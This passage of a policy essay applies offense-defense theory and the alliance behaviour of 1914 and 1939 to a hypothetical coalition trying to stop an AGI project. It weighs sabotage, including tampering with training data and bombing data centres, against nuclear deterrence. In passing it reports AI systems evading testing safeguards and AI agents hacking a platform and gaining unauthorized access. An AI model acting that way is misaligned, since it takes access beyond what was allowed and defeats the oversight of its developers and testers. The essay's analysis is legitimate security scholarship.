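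Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, proposes that a new technology favors offense if it increases the difference between a state's expected payoff from attacking and from defending. This differs from the chance that a particular attacker will win. Germany did well with tanks in 1940 partly because it learned how to use them before its enemies did, which Fearon would call a change in the balance of power. If every army had used tanks equally well, defenders might have kept the advantage, as many analysts thought they did when NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other in the 1970s and 1980s. Whether conditions in the late 1930s favored the attacker, as Christensen and Snyder claim, therefore depends partly on the definition used.

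Fearon sees three obstacles to measuring the offense-defense balance by looking at weapons. Several inventions usually arrive together, as railroads and breech-loading rifles did in the nineteenth century, and there is no obvious way to add up their effects. The same invention may favor attack for one state and defense for another. And a weapon's effect depends on how armies use it and what else they have.

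Chaim Kaufmann and Charles Glaser had a partial answer, which Fearon finds persuasive. An analyst can avoid classifying weapons by estimating the ratio of forces that one particular state would need to attack another, as military planners already do. However, this approach no longer gives a single balance for the whole international system.

Christensen and Snyder assume in their table that all states share one perception of whether offense or defense has the advantage, but their own treatment of Britain as the outlier of 1914 suggests that assessing each state separately is worth the added complexity. Anyone applying the theory to a restraint coalition would similarly need to estimate each member's perception separately.

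For comparisons between whole periods, Fearon looks at the wars themselves. If they are long, with few decisive battles, he concludes that defense had the advantage, and if they are short and decisive, he concludes that offense did. On this measure defense was stronger from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1913. His figures for wars with great powers on both sides, which he takes from a data set compiled by Levy, are striking:

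| | 1648–1789 (defense stronger) | 1815–1913 (offense stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wars | 20 | 4 |
| Wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length in years | 6 | 0.4 |
| Average number of great powers taking part | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Theorists such as Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera expected war to be more common when offense has the advantage, but war was much rarer at such times. Fearon's explanation is partly that a greater risk of total defeat makes leaders careful, which Van Evera disputed.

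He illustrates it with a state that values territory at the square root of its share of the region, so it fears losing its last territory more than it wants to gain the same amount when it already has plenty. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, fighting is worth 0.5 to this state, the same as holding a quarter of the region in peace. If war can also end in a stalemate that leaves the state with half the region, and all three outcomes are equally likely, fighting is worth about 0.57, the same as holding 32 percent. The state would therefore accept a smaller share in peace to avoid the all-or-nothing war than to avoid the war that could end in stalemate.

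Fearon also cites a study of wars from 1815 to 1975, which found that 44 percent of regimes that started a war and lost it were violently replaced during the war or within three years. State A would have reason to consider this risk before attacking project X, whatever its partners did.

Christensen and Snyder could accept most of this, because how often wars happen is a separate question from how far they spread. The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with their theory. If faith in attack makes states rush to help their allies, wars should draw in more great powers when offense has the advantage, but the wars of 1815–1913 drew in fewer. The shortness of these wars can't fully explain this, because the theory predicts that states expecting a short war will join at once.

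Fearon does not use his figures this way, and they are a rough test at best. The later period includes only four wars and ends just before the war the theory was built to explain. The figures also show how wars turned out, which may differ from what leaders expected. Leaders' faith in attack was strongest after 1890, when the great powers of Europe were not fighting one another.

Fearon also argues that if states understand that a new technology would make attack much easier, they might agree to threaten retaliation against anyone who adopts it. If the agreement worked, a technology that favored attack would have led to peace. This argument bears directly on a restraint coalition. Fearon criticizes Christensen and Snyder for not developing the implication that alliances may offset the dangers of an offensive advantage. They treat tight alliances as a way for local wars to spread, but a tight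 alliance may also deter the state that would have started one.

### What German leaders expected in 1914

Christensen and Snyder thought that German leaders had stumbled into World War I through misguided attempts to make Germany safe. They said that even followers of Fritz Fischer, the historian best known for blaming Germany for the war, accepted that Germany had not wanted a war on that scale.

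Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, used newly available evidence to argue that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. On his account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory and did not misjudge what modern war would be like. Jack Snyder disputed this in an exchange with Lieber, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

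If Lieber is right, the German part of the 1990 argument is seriously weakened. According to the theory, a government that expected a long war should have felt able to let Austria-Hungary fight alone for a while. Germany's full commitment would then need another explanation, and the obvious one is that Germany wanted to dominate Europe.

This objection is weaker against the French and Russian parts of the argument. Russian planners could fear a rapid French defeat whether or not the Germans expected one. The theory concerns states deciding whether to help an ally, so their expectations matter most.

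### The 1860s, and attempts to repair the theory

Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Austria and France each had good reason to fear Prussia and might have been safer with the other's help, but they did not form an alliance. James Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, argues that balance-of-power theories and offense-defense theories both wrongly predict one.

His own explanation is that alliances and armies both create political difficulties at home. To build an army, a government has to take resources from the rest of the economy, and to gain an ally, it has to give up interests that conflict with the ally's. Austria and France armed separately because each found this politically easier. A member of a restraint coalition might likewise spend money on protecting itself from X rather than accept A's terms for a joint attack.

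The strength of Morrow's case against the theory depends on whether Austrian and French leaders thought attack was easy. He assumes that leaders who adopt offensive war plans believe this. His approach has the advantage of using only what leaders knew before the war, but it could mislead, because a government might plan to attack and still expect a long war, as in Lieber's account of Germany. Historians also generally think that Napoleon III expected Austria and Prussia to wear each other down in 1866, which would make French inaction look like ordinary buck-passing.

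Christensen (1997), in *Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940*, returned to the theory, covering a period that includes these wars. He wanted to combine views of offense and defense with both the number of great powers and the distribution of capabilities among them.

The distribution of strength can affect an ally's decision even when attack is equally easy. Suppose that an aggressor has a strength of 3 and needs an advantage of 1.5 to 1 to win. It can conquer a state with a strength of 2, but not one with a strength of 2.5, against which its advantage is only 1.2 to 1, so an ally can safely wait in the second case. This would help explain Stalin's behavior, since he overrated the strength of the French and British as well as the effectiveness of defense in general. In the example of project X, B's decision would similarly depend on how capable it thought A was and how hard it thought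 such projects were to stop.

Each repair makes the theory fit more cases but also makes it harder to refute. John Vasquez criticized the 1990 article as part of a wider argument that balance-of-power research was degenerating, meaning that scholars kept adding assumptions to save a theory from contrary evidence. His criticism has some merit, because Christensen and Snyder turned to perceptions after finding that the real balance between offense and defense predicted the wrong error before both wars.

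Christensen and Snyder (1997) replied in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* that their version explains more than Waltz's with few additions, does not contradict the core of his theory, and has worked in new domains. This fairly defends the theory as a research program. But scholars who apply a theory to a new case usually know how the case turned out, so a successful application is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

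A statistical test covering many alliances would be more convincing, but none appears to compare what leaders believed about offense and defense with how they treated their allies. Such a test would be hard to carry out, because a researcher would need to know what each government privately expected each year. Fearon's method cannot supply this because it needs several decades of wars to produce a single estimate.

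Uncertainty could also explain why states passed the buck in the 1930s. Shirkey and Savic (2017) analyze buck-passing in Western Europe with a model in which states are uncertain about a threat and can act later. A government in that position may wait simply because it expects to learn more about the aggressor. This is compatible with Christensen and Snyder's account, in which faith in French defenses allowed Britain to wait until Hitler's intentions were clear. A state can wait for more information only if it expects to survive the delay.

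The change in Russian policy between 1910 and 1914 is the evidence that best withstands these objections. It does not depend on who started the war or on what German leaders privately expected, and the new estimate went against what Russian officers had wanted to do. It supports the fairly modest claim that a state is more likely to join a fight early if it thinks its ally may lose quickly and that its own help could prevent the loss. Whether B would follow A against project X then depends on whether B thinks A would fail without its help, and whether B expects any chance to act after A has failed.

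## Whether a decisive AGI lead is an offensive advantage

The belief that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage differs from the generals' belief in 1914 that attackers would win quickly, because the generals had in mind armies that already existed. The owner of project X cannot attack anyone with an AGI it has not built, and until it builds one, the coalition is the side that would attack. "Attack is easy" could therefore mean that X's owner will be able to conquer the members later, or that the members can destroy X now. Allies may behave quite differently depending on which they believe.

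### Cost and timing

In the 1978 article from which Christensen and Snyder took their extra variable, Robert Jervis separated two questions about the offense-defense balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces each side already has, a state does better by striking first or by absorbing the other side's blow. Jervis expected the first question to matter most for arms races and the second to matter most in a crisis.

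The two answers often go together, but not always, and they can differ between kinds of fighting in the same war. In 1914 the armies of Europe expected a large reward for striking first, and their governments rushed them toward one another. The navies did not expect such a reward, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in port, so they began the war by preparing to defend themselves.

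A coalition against project X has a cost advantage if wrecking data centers is cheaper than protecting them, and a reason to hurry if an attack this month would work better than one next month. If X's data centers will stay cheap to wreck until X succeeds, the coalition has a large cost advantage but gains little by hurrying, as long as it knows roughly when X will succeed. If X's owner is moving its computers into bunkers, the coalition has a reason to hurry even if an attack is already expensive. Timing matters more for chain-ganging than cost does, because France and Russia committed themselves early in the expectation that the war would be decided quickly.

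### Four beliefs in one phrase

Someone who calls AGI a decisive advantage may hold up to four beliefs:

- The first state to have AGI could subdue all the others.
- A small lead in AI would grow instead of closing.
- Nobody could reverse the result.
- Outsiders can stop a project before it succeeds, or they cannot.

A government can accept some of these and reject others. In 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons, an enormous advantage, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

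*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two degrees of power to subdue others, "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly." A state with subnuclear dominance might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, or much better drones, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage, because the state could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down whatever its rivals fired.

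A small lead is usually expected to grow because AI could take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Suppose that X begins to speed up one month before its nearest rival. By the end of that month, X has made ten months of ordinary progress and the rival has made one, so a one-month lead in capability has become a ten-month lead. The rival is still only a month behind in calendar time, however, so whether the lead is decisive depends on what X's owner can do with the better system in that month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* is a source for *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

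Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that there is no threshold of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would let a state automatically dominate the rest by reaching it a week early. A state's advantage depends on the size of its lead, and a rival whose AI stays nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose its power. This is a problem for a restraint coalition because, if its members have agreed to stop developing their own AI, the gap between them and X will grow even if X progresses at an ordinary pace. A member could protect itself by keeping up with X, but it would then be doing the development that the coalition exists to prevent.

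In Jervis's terms, the belief that nobody could reverse the result is partly a belief that defense is strong. He noted that an attacker who can quickly put up strong defenses may be able to keep what it has taken, which is why Britain and France found it so hard to push Germany out of France in the First World War. A lasting AGI lead would make it easy for its owner to conquer others and very hard for them to win back what they had lost.

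Leaders before the two world wars held different combinations of these beliefs:

| Belief | 1914 | 1938–39 | Decisive AGI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner could subdue the others | Yes, one after another | No, French and British defenses would hold | Yes, all of them |
| A small lead grows | Yes, an early victory frees the army for the next enemy | No, a long war wears the aggressor down | Yes, AI speeds up AI research |
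| Nobody could reverse the result | Not needed, since losing the next campaign was bad enough | Not expected | Yes |
| Others can stop the threat | Only if the allies fight together from the start | Yes, and an ally might do most of it | Disputed |

In both historical cases, stopping the threat mainly meant helping someone hold a line against an advancing army. Stopping X means breaking into it or destroying it, so an advantage for the attacker has a different effect. In 1914 states needed allies because they expected attack to be easy, and France might fall before Russia was ready. If attacking X is just as easy, A might be able to wreck the project by itself and not need allies.

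For example, suppose A and B each have a strength of 2, and X's defenses have a strength of 1. If an attacker needs an advantage of only 1.5 to 1, A can destroy X alone. If it needs 3 to 1, A will fail alone but succeed with B. Here the allies need each other when attack is harder, the reverse of the situation in 1914.

The belief about whether outsiders can stop the project therefore matters most for predicting what the coalition will do. The other three beliefs explain why its members want X to fail, but they apply equally to A and B and don't indicate how many states would be needed to stop the project.

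### Why sabotage might be easy

The main argument that sabotage would be easy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state building a superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so the rivals would act before finding out whether it could. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

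They mention two earlier proposals to stop a rival before it had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. These examples show that the idea can tempt people who would normally reject it. But neither attack took place, so the examples are weak evidence that a government would carry one out.

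Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe escalating measures that a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would first use spies to find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training data or quietly degrade the training, so that the finished AI performs badly. If this failed, the state could openly attack the systems that cool or power the rival's data centers. After that, it could bomb the data centers themselves or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

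They have several reasons for thinking this would work. A government could spy on most AI companies using only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so engineers may not notice it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could still sabotage it during construction or recruit someone inside.

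On this account, a state should expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." If that expectation deters X's owner from starting, nobody has to attack. But if X's owner goes ahead anyway, each member of the coalition can leave the attack to four others capable of stopping the project. The case that A needs B is therefore weaker if sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest.

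To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states agree not to fortify their data centers, because even a rumor that a rival was doing so could cause alarm. Such an agreement would also give coalition members less reason to strike at the first sign of danger, because projects would stay easy to attack for longer.

### Why it might not be

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program, since cyberattacks might not be enough and bombing data centers could lead to nuclear war.

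Delaney breaks the sabotage argument into three steps, using the example of China trying to stop the United States, and puts a probability on each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

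Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so Delaney can multiply them to get about 25 percent for the whole sequence. The first two alone give 42 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that someone can find the logic of sabotage strong and still doubt that sabotage would prevent superintelligence.

A six-month delay might be enough for a rival that is close behind and wants time to catch up, but a coalition that wants to prevent AGI altogether would have to attack again. X's owner would probably be better prepared the next time. It could move to hardened underground sites or spread the training over many smaller ones. Delaney answers that defending against such attacks would take a lot of time and money because AI chips are currently concentrated in a few places, but X's owner has an obvious reason to spread them out.

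Sabotage also depends on how fast AI improves. According to Delaney, a rival could miss a very sudden takeoff, while a very slow one might never create a dangerous gap. An intermediate pace of months to years would give a rival time to see the danger and act. Even then, it might not know when to act, because X's owner could add computing power gradually and never take a step large enough to justify an attack. Delaney notes that a vague threat can still deter, as NATO's does even though Russian pilots approaching its airspace don't know exactly what would get them shot down. This may help a single state, but the lack of a clear signal is more of a problem for several states that have to agree on a date.

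Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that protecting some targets from such attacks may achieve little if others remain exposed, because an attacker can choose among many, including chip factories, power lines and researchers. But he says that crippling American AI with physical attacks would take more than a few small ones. He adds that a state has little reason not to attempt a cheap attack, even if it will almost certainly fail.

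An easy attack on X may therefore not be enough to stop it. A could try a cyberattack on its own because it takes few resources, then find that only a much larger operation would work. B would then know that A needs help, but X's owner would also know that someone is trying to destroy its project.

### The case against easy conquest

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize for winning is larger than

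(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a cost that the attacker bears either way. With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worth making for a prize of about 12. With a 10 percent chance of success, the prize would have to exceed 910. A country whose weapons can survive an attack is therefore fairly safe if it waits.

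The paper assumes that an AGI under its owner's control would bring total domination and leave the second state unable to retaliate, so waiting would offer no protection. Much of the model's contrast with a nuclear standoff depends on this assumption, which is the one critics find least convincing.

James Fearon, who worked in the 1990s on measuring the offense-defense balance, rejects the view that a decisive AGI lead is an offensive advantage in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To conquer a nuclear-armed state safely, he argues, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed essentially all of its weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.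 If it had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the strike would succeed about 37 percent of the time. If each was 99.99 percent reliable, it would succeed about 90 percent of the time. A government would have no good way to tell which reliability figure was right.

The weaker state could also take countermeasures:

- It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use codes on paper.
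- It could build decoys and choose the routes of its weapons at random.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could move its missile submarines to a large lake. Fearon credits a colleague with this suggestion, which names Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
- If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

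A large economic lead would not change this. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon also guesses that AGI would favor the defender in conventional war, because an attacking army has to cross open ground, where better surveillance would make it easier to hit.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (L. C. R. Patell and Guest, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a then-unpublished manuscript by Coates. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a level it would find disastrous. Many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time, and Coates thinks this unlikely even if only one state had powerful AI.

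The best reply to Fearon is that countermeasures protect a state only if it can build them before the leader attacks. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the new American missile submarines. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, by 2030 AI is making undersea sensing improve ten times faster. When the last of the twelve submarines first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service.

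AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, adds that the leader could build its weapons more cheaply. The article suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then afford the large projects that a first strike requires, and its rivals would struggle to respond in time.

This makes a temporary weakness more plausible, but still nobody can test the operation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, take this view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They accept that a very fast takeoff could leave other states vulnerable for a while. But they think even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would be a huge gamble, because ten warheads out of 200 would survive.

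Fearon's argument should reassure some members of a coalition more than others. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can doubt that X's owner would ever subdue it. A middle power with no nuclear weapons and no reliable nuclear-armed ally has much less reason to doubt this, and Fearon expects AGI to be useful against such states. His argument also concerns what one state could do to another. He says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, so his argument should do little to reassure members who mainly fear that X's owner will lose control.

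If X's owner has nuclear weapons, those weapons also protect X. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. To win, the coalition would have to accept more risk than a government defending a project on its own soil. So the more persuasive members find Fearon's argument, the less threatening X will seem to them, and the more dangerous it will seem to bomb.

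### When the fear is enough

A state might still attack to prevent a decisive advantage that was never possible. Mueller expects leaders' beliefs about AGI to matter more for stability than how close it is or what it can do. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI made nuclear weapons easier to find, every nuclear power would have to assume that it was more likely to lose its own.

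Patell and Guest use a simple model to show that even a small risk of aggression can give a state reason to start a preventive war. The state can start the war and suffer a loss of c, or let a rival gain a decisive advantage and risk a larger loss, V, if the rival uses it aggressively. The rival has signaled that it would hold back, but it will change its mind with probability p. The state should start the war if p is greater than c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, a slightly more than 10 percent chance that the rival will change its mind is enough.

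The same comparison applies when a government doubts that AGI would be decisive. It might think there is a 50 percent chance that AGI would be decisive, and a 30 percent chance that the rival would then abuse it. The chance of disaster is then 15 percent, which is unlikely but still above the threshold.

However, this threshold applies only if the war is certain to prevent the advantage. If the war succeeds only with probability s, the threshold rises to c/(sV). An attack that works half the time needs a 20 percent chance of disaster to justify it, so the same government would now hold back. The cost of the war matters just as much. If retaliation could be nuclear, c might be nearly as large as V, and the government would have to be almost certain of disaster before it attacked.

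Fear of a decisive advantage can thus drive policy even if Fearon and Coates are right about the facts. But to attack, a frightened government must also believe that the attack would work and that it could bear the consequences.

### Which beliefs the 1990 argument needs

Christensen and Snyder's argument requires coalition members to think that X could subdue them, and that a member who waits will soon lose the chance to prevent it. A lead that grows quickly would create this urgency. Members do not also have to believe that the result would be irreversible. Russia rushed to help France because it feared facing the whole German army a few weeks later, not because it expected German rule to last forever.

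It also requires members to think that A would probably fail alone but could succeed with their help. Believing that AGI is powerful is not enough to justify this view, which depends on how well X can protect itself today. If members hold all of these beliefs, their position resembles that of France and Russia in 1914, and they have a strong reason to join A at once.

The prediction reverses if members are just as afraid of AGI but think that any one of them could easily stop X. They would then have a reason to leave the job to A, even though they believed that X would have an enormous offensive advantage later and that they had one now. Stalin left Germany to France because he trusted French defenses, whereas members would leave X to A because they trusted A's ability to attack. If members thought that no coalition could stop X, they would have little reason to join A or wait for it, and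 might instead try to strengthen their own defenses or make terms with X's owner.

X's owner could cause members to change position. If it began moving its data centers underground, members that had been content to leave the attack to A might decide that A now needed their help, and that they had to act before the bunkers were finished. If they didn't notice in time and still thought sabotage was easy, they could let A attack alone and be as surprised by its failure as Stalin was by the fall of France.

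## Who believes in a decisive lead, and how such beliefs form

Coalition members would act like France and Russia in 1914 only if they believed that X could soon subdue them. World leaders talked a great deal about AI in the autumn of 2026, but mostly about winning a race or keeping AI under control. They said little in public about one state using AGI to gain permanent power over all the others.

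### The United States: talk of winning

American officials talk most openly about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and report that his administration wants "global AI dominance." In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI.

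A politician can say all this without believing in a decisive advantage. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five different AI races between the United States and China, in an article mentioned in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A president who expects the winner to sell the world its software could use the same slogan as one who expects the winner to disarm every rival. The comparison with the Manhattan Project comes closer to a belief in dominance.

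American chip policy is better evidence of what officials believe than the slogans are. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and conclude that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. If officials thought that the first AGI would settle who ruled the world, they would have little reason to let companies sell their main rival the chips needed to build it. They might have hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but that would be a strange risk to take if they held this belief.

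The United States also shows no interest in joining a restraint coalition. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), an account of that week from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A government that did come to believe in a decisive lead might try harder to gain that lead itself, so the belief creates a restraint coalition only among states that do not expect to gain it.

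### China: few public signs of a race

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, nor is China obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the claim of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States.

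The sources they list for China's behavior are a newsletter, a news article in *Nature*, a magazine essay and a post on a university blog, all published between spring 2025 and April 2026. None is a Chinese government document. They also point readers to an October 2025 NBC News report with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of outside commentary up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private or have concluded since.

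Delaney suggests that Chinese leaders might be less worried partly because a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the AI behind today's chatbots, will scale to superintelligence. But Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, with the help of very capable spies, so this skepticism might not last if strong evidence emerges against it.

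China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security. His statement is very weak evidence of what his government believes about AGI, because a government terrified of an American AGI could say the same thing as one that thought AGI was a fantasy.

Chinese officials could also come to fear American dominance even if no one in Washington is planning it. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. These military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they might see a company's product launch as a step in a government plan.

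### Middle powers: fear of losing control

On September 21, 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The signatories warned that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They asked for mandatory testing before companies release new models, and proposed exploring an international institution that could verify what developers were doing and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed."

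That institution would have some of the mechanisms a restraint coalition needs, but the signatories mentioned neither stopping anyone by force nor one state dominating the rest. Their main worry about inequality was that some countries would have less access to the benefits of AI.

Seven weeks later the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration in Paris with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada's office, 2026) again concerns misuse and loss of control. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more alarmed when he warned a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants states to agree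 on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

These governments may fear domination more than they admit. They had reason not to call American AI a threat to other countries' independence, because American companies are going to sign the declaration and several of the signatories rely on the United States for their defense. The idea was being discussed at the UN, where Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of the three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

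But if the public statements are sincere, a member that fears losing control of AI has as much reason to stop an ally's project as a rival's. In the example of project X, B might refuse to help A destroy X if A planned to keep building its own AGI afterward.

### How leaders got it wrong before

Christensen and Snyder offered two hypotheses about why leaders misjudged the offense-defense balance before both world wars.

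One explanation is that leaders learn from formative experiences, especially the last major war. European wars before 1914 had often been short and decisive, so most people expected attacks to succeed. After the trench warfare of 1914–18, most people expected defenders to hold.

The second was that organizations promote the beliefs that suit them. Armies that escape civilian control tend to favor offensive strategies, and before 1914 this helped produce what scholars call a "cult of the offensive." Civilians had much firmer control in the 1930s, and Christensen and Snyder suggest that civilian leaders may have developed a "cult of the defensive," which gave them strategic excuses for leaving the fighting to others.

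Christensen and Snyder did not try to establish whether experience or organizational interest better explained leaders' beliefs about attack and defense. Their two cases could not have settled the question, because both explanations predict faith in attack before 1914 and faith in defense before 1939. With AGI, the two could easily push leaders in different directions, so it would help to know which had mattered more.

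### What leaders might learn from

No state has fought a war with AGI, so leaders will have to draw on other experiences. We can only guess which ones they will choose, but some candidates are already visible.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. Aguirre reports that a UN scientific panel later warned that safeguards were "unravelling." The 22 leaders who signed the September call evidently had such incidents in mind. They have seen AI escape its makers' control but have not yet seen a state use AI to subdue another, which may be why they talk much more about controlling AI than about conquest.

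Officials could draw opposite lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. An official who thinks of 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, may expect the first state with AGI to be far more powerful than the rest, while one who thinks of 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, may expect rivals to catch up quickly.

Leaders also have the recent example of Iran's bombing of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. A government could conclude from this that X would be easy to stop, but that conclusion would be dangerous if X's owner had nuclear weapons or had spread its computers over many hardened sites. Europeans before 1914 made a similar mistake when they expected a war between two great alliances to go like the short wars they remembered.

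### Who gains from the belief

In 1914 general staffs had expert knowledge of war and a stake in how their governments planned to fight it. AI developers are in a similar position today. Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the story of an AI race. Citing Jack Snyder, who co-wrote the 1990 article, they compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Their examples of race talk include an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

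Developers do not all take the same position, however. At the Security Council meeting in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for ways for states to assess advanced AI and verify one another's compliance. Both sorts of message make AI sound extremely powerful, so developers would probably strengthen the belief that AGI matters enormously. Whether they favored restraint would depend on whom it restrained. A developer based in A would benefit if the coalition destroyed X and left A's companies alone.

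Security agencies already help shape leaders' views. Burnham based his warning on conversations with the heads of AI companies and with Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned companies about threats from AI and urged them to adopt it (Berger 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). An agency that expects money and authority for dealing with a threat has some reason to stress how close the threat is.

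The agencies that would carry out sabotage are the nearest equivalent of the general staffs of 1914. They would gain influence if their governments thought sabotage worked, so they may be tempted to overrate it. But the effect on the alliance could be the reverse of 1914. If A's agency told everyone it could disable X on its own, A would be more likely to attack, and B more likely to leave the job to A.

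Finance ministries would probably favor delay. They would have to cover the cost of an attack and of lost trade with X's owner, so they would welcome any estimate that AGI was many years away or that another member could handle it. This would resemble the civilian cult of the defensive of the 1930s. This guess is the most speculative of the set, and a finance ministry that expected AGI to wreck its country's economy might argue for early action instead.

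### Would believers attack?

Analysts disagree sharply about whether fear of a decisive advantage would lead to a preventive attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect rivals to sabotage any project that nears dominance, at one extreme. Miles Brundage also warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

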